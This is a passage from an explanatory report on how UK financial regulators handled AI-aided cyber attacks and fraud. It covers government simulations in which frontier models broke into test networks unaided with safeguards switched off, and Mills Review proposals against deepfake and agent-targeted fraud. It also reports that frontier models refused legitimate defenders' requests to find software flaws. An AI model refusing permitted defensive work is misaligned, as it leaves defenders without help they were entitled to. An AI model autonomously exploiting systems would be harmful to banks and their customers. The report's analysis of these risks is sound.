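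How much the reports reveal about AI will depend on what firms consider important. A bank that uses an AI company's model to approve loans should report the contract, but a bank that considers the same model an office tool may leave it out, even if hundreds of its staff rely on it.

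## Fraud and cyber attacks

The Amazon failure of October 2025 was an accident, but criminals can also take a bank's systems offline on purpose. In January the Treasury Committee found that AI could increase the number and scale of cyber attacks on financial firms, as well as fraud against their customers. It made no separate recommendation on either. The stress tests and supplier oversight that the MPs wanted would help with some cyber attacks, but would not help a customer whom a criminal had tricked into sending money.

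### What changed in the spring

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is strikingly good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. A bank that finds a flaw first can fix it, while an attacker can use it to break into any system that runs the same software. According to Bruce, Bailey said Anthropic might have found how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

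The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first to complete a simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI thought the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, so Anthropic could not have contained the danger by restricting its own models. AISI also found that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*.

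### The joint statement in May

On 15 May the FCA, the Bank and HM Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They judged that current models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost. They said firms should take active steps in five areas:

- Governance: boards should understand the risk and allow for it when they decide what to spend, including on old systems that the maker no longer supports.
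- Flaws in software: firms should be able to rank and fix them faster and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate.
- Suppliers: firms should know which outside software and services they rely on, including free open-source code, and be ready to fix flaws that other people find in it.
- Protection: firms should limit what an attacker could reach, and consider AI defences that work as fast as an AI attack.
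- Recovery: firms should be able to respond to disruption and restore services quickly.

The authorities added they did not intend the note to set new expectations, but the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) took it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules to frontier AI.

The statement came about five weeks after Mythos Preview, before the MPs had asked for anything like it. That was quick for three public bodies the MPs had accused of waiting. But it set no deadlines, such as how many days a bank may take to fix a serious flaw, and a well-run bank would have found little new in it. When a member of the House of Lords asked in June what the government was doing about AI and cyber risk in finance, Livermore cited the statement and the Treasury's work with the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. The Bank co-chairs that group with UK Finance, and it issued more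 detailed guidance to firms the same month.

### Hillier's letter and the Bank's reply

Hillier wrote to Bailey about frontier AI and cyber security on 25 June, eleven days before the FCA published the Mills Review. The same day, she wrote about frontier AI to the FCA and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. The Committee published the latter two letters as *Correspondence to FCA on frontier AI models, dated 25 June 2026* (2026) and *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026).

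Among other questions, she asked the Bank which part of the system led on financial services and whether the Bank had received government support. In his reply of 9 July, Bailey called cyber resilience "inherently a shared responsibility" between regulators, government and the security authorities. The NCSC provided intelligence on threats and coordinated the national response, and AISI provided expertise on the models. His most direct answer was in a footnote, which named HM Treasury as the lead government department for the financial sector's resilience. He did not name one body that would take charge during an attack.

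Bailey said the new models could cause trouble even if no criminal used them. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. Somebody has to check each one, write a fix if it is real and test that the fix doesn't break anything else. Banks then have to install the fix.

If a bank installs 50 fixes a month and one fix in 200 causes an outage, it will have an outage about every four months. If the number of fixes rises to 200 a month and the bank installs them all, it will have an outage every month, even if it tests each fix as carefully as before. If it still installs only 50, it will have 900 known flaws waiting after six months, and attackers may know about them too. Many banks run the same software and would be installing the same fixes in the same week, which is why Bailey thought this could threaten the whole system.

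He also told Hillier that the Bank was considering whether firms' ability to recover was still good enough. It might expect more for the systems behind services critical to financial stability. One option was a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm reinstalls everything on empty machines cut off from the infected network. This removes malicious software that might have survived in a back-up, but it can take a long time. Another option was a stand-in facility, a separate system that would provide a minimum service while the firm recovered. For example, it might let customers make card payments but not apply for a mortgage. The Bank had not decided to require either, but it was preparing a consultation on cyber risk that would cover frontier AI.

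Five days later Bobby Dean told Bailey that critics would say "I told you so", because the Committee's inquiry had heard that the sector might be under-prepared. According to the Treasury Committee transcript, Bailey replied that the developers had been surprised too, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom he had spoken to. Dean then asked whether he still thought the existing frameworks were fine and could be technology-agnostic. Bailey explained the difference between cyber attacks and banks' own use of AI, but did not answer yes or no.

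Mythos Preview surprised its developers, so the regulators can fairly be excused for not predicting it. That surprise does less to justify their policy of acting once a risk becomes clear, because the MPs had complained that AI might not leave enough time for that.

### Attackers had fewer limits by December

Bailey's letter listed several limits that were still holding attackers back in July. A model that succeeded in a simulation might fail against a well-defended bank. The most advanced models struggled to work reliably and covertly in demanding conditions, and were expensive to use at scale. Only trusted partners had access to the most powerful versions. He warned that these limits might not last.

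On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network it has built. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls than the one Mythos Preview beat in April, and its designers did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

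The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore does not show whether the model could have stayed hidden from a bank's security staff, or whether someone with the public version could break into a real company.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, reported more mixed results. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Bailey's point about the best-defended targets still partly held, but it offers little reassurance to firms with ordinary defences.

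Access to Astra changed the most. OpenAI delayed the model's release in August because of its hacking abilities, but had made it broadly available as GPT-6 Astra by the end of September. OpenAI (2026) described it as its first model to reach the Critical level on the company's own scale of cyber capability. An attacker now has to get past OpenAI's safeguards to use it, and Bailey had written that such safeguards are "known to not be universally reliable".

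Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have much weaker safeguards. In 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind the best models, and AISI found that the gap had since narrowed. If it stays that short, open models could match Astra some time in 2027. But AISI compared models from before the jumps of spring 2026, and it cautioned that open models might not make the same jumps.

Attacks increased later than the models' abilities did. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), published on 3 November, officials said that software makers were fixing far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).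 The attackers often used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new.

That detail means that an attacker can harm a bank without a model like Astra, and that the basic precautions in the May statement would stop many of these attacks. It also makes the statement's lack of deadlines look more serious, since the firms most at risk are those that have put off the basics for years. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result.

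### Mills on deepfakes and false identities

Bailey's reply dealt with cyber attacks, so the fullest answer to the MPs' finding on fraud came from Mills. He expects AI mainly to speed up existing kinds of fraud and to let many more criminals commit them convincingly. Scammers once had to choose between sending the same clumsy email to a million people and spending days researching one victim. AI reduces the work enough that they can research everyone and tailor their approach to each person.

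Suppose a retired teacher gets a phone call from someone who sounds exactly like his daughter. The caller says she has lost her bag abroad and needs £3,000, and gives him the details of a friend's bank account. The caller is a criminal who has cloned the daughter's voice from a video she posted online. The friend is a synthetic identity, a false person the criminal made from stolen and invented details, with AI-generated documents good enough to pass the bank's checks.

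Several companies had a chance to notice signs of the fraud. The phone company might have seen the same number call hundreds of people that morning. The bank that held the false account might have seen six strangers pay into it in its first week, and the teacher's bank might have seen that he had never sent money there before. None of these facts proves fraud, but together they would justify holding the payment while somebody called him back.

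The people Mills consulted complained that this kind of information was shared slowly and inconsistently, that new types of fraud were hard to detect, and that responses often came too late. Firms record the same facts in different formats and are unsure what the law lets them pass on, and both problems get worse when the money crosses a border. Mills proposes a minimum set of warning signs that firms, regulators and their partners would all collect and share consistently.

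This is a sensible proposal, but the FCA could not carry it out alone. It does not regulate phone companies or social media platforms, so it could ask them to take part but not order them to. Sharing can also hurt innocent people. If one bank wrongly marks the teacher's account as suspicious and shares the warning, every other bank could refuse him. Mills accepts that the sharing must be lawful and proportionate, but does not say how somebody would get a false warning removed.

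Mills also considers what could happen when customers use AI agents. People who get used to approving whatever their agent prepares may stop questioning it, and some fraud could take place entirely between pieces of software. A criminal would then only need to mislead the father's agent, rather than imitate the daughter's voice. Parts of the defence would have to work as fast as that software. Mills would let AI sort lower-risk alerts but keep people in charge of decisions that could harm a customer. He warns that badly tested systems could overwhelm staff with alerts they cannot act on.

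Mills also recommends closer links between the FCA teams that authorise firms, supervise them, gather intelligence and take enforcement action. A warning that reaches one team would then quickly reach whoever can act on it, inside or outside the FCA. None of his seven recommendations is specifically about fraud, though he says better coordination and the AI supervision tools would both help.

Mills gives no estimate in the chapter of how much money AI-aided fraud already costs, and relies mostly on what respondents told him and on other organisations' assessments. There is little doubt that the problem is growing, but without a figure the FCA will find it hard to tell whether its measures are working. In July Bailey also said he expected AI to make scams more convincing, in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (Bailey, 2026).

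### Whether defenders get the same models

Mills thought it reasonable to assume that cyber-attack abilities like those of Mythos Preview would be widely available by 2030. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards, less than three months after his review came out. His advice to fix basic weaknesses first is still good, but firms have much less time to follow it than he expected.

Hillier asked in June who was in the lead. Mills does not answer this in his chapter, and the MPs learned more about it from Bailey's footnote. Mills describes the FCA's Cyber Coordination Group, in which firms share what they learn about threats, and expects that kind of cooperation to become more important.

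Mills wrote that both firms and regulators would have to be able to use "many of the same AI capabilities" as attackers. Dean pursued this at the July hearing, asking what access financial firms had to frontier models. Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, said that firms were testing the models on their own systems. He said defenders typically got access before attackers, which gave them time to find their own weaknesses.

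Many defenders with access to frontier models found that the models refused their requests, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker. In August OpenAI offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). That helps a bank that can pass the vetting and has staff who know how to use the model. A small building society may meet neither condition, and Mills's chapter does not explain how it would get the access he says it needs.

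Attackers have an advantage over defenders even when both use the same AI model. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders, says UK official*. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the system it is trying to enter. A bank that lets an agent change its payment system overnight could cause the outage it was trying to prevent, so it will want people to check the changes first, which takes time.

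Early access to a model helps defenders most if the developer delays wider release long enough for banks to use it. But neither the Bank nor the FCA decides when an American company releases a model. Bailey told Hillier that more progress on international cooperation would be important, and later told Daily Mail readers that the Bank had called for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before their wider release.
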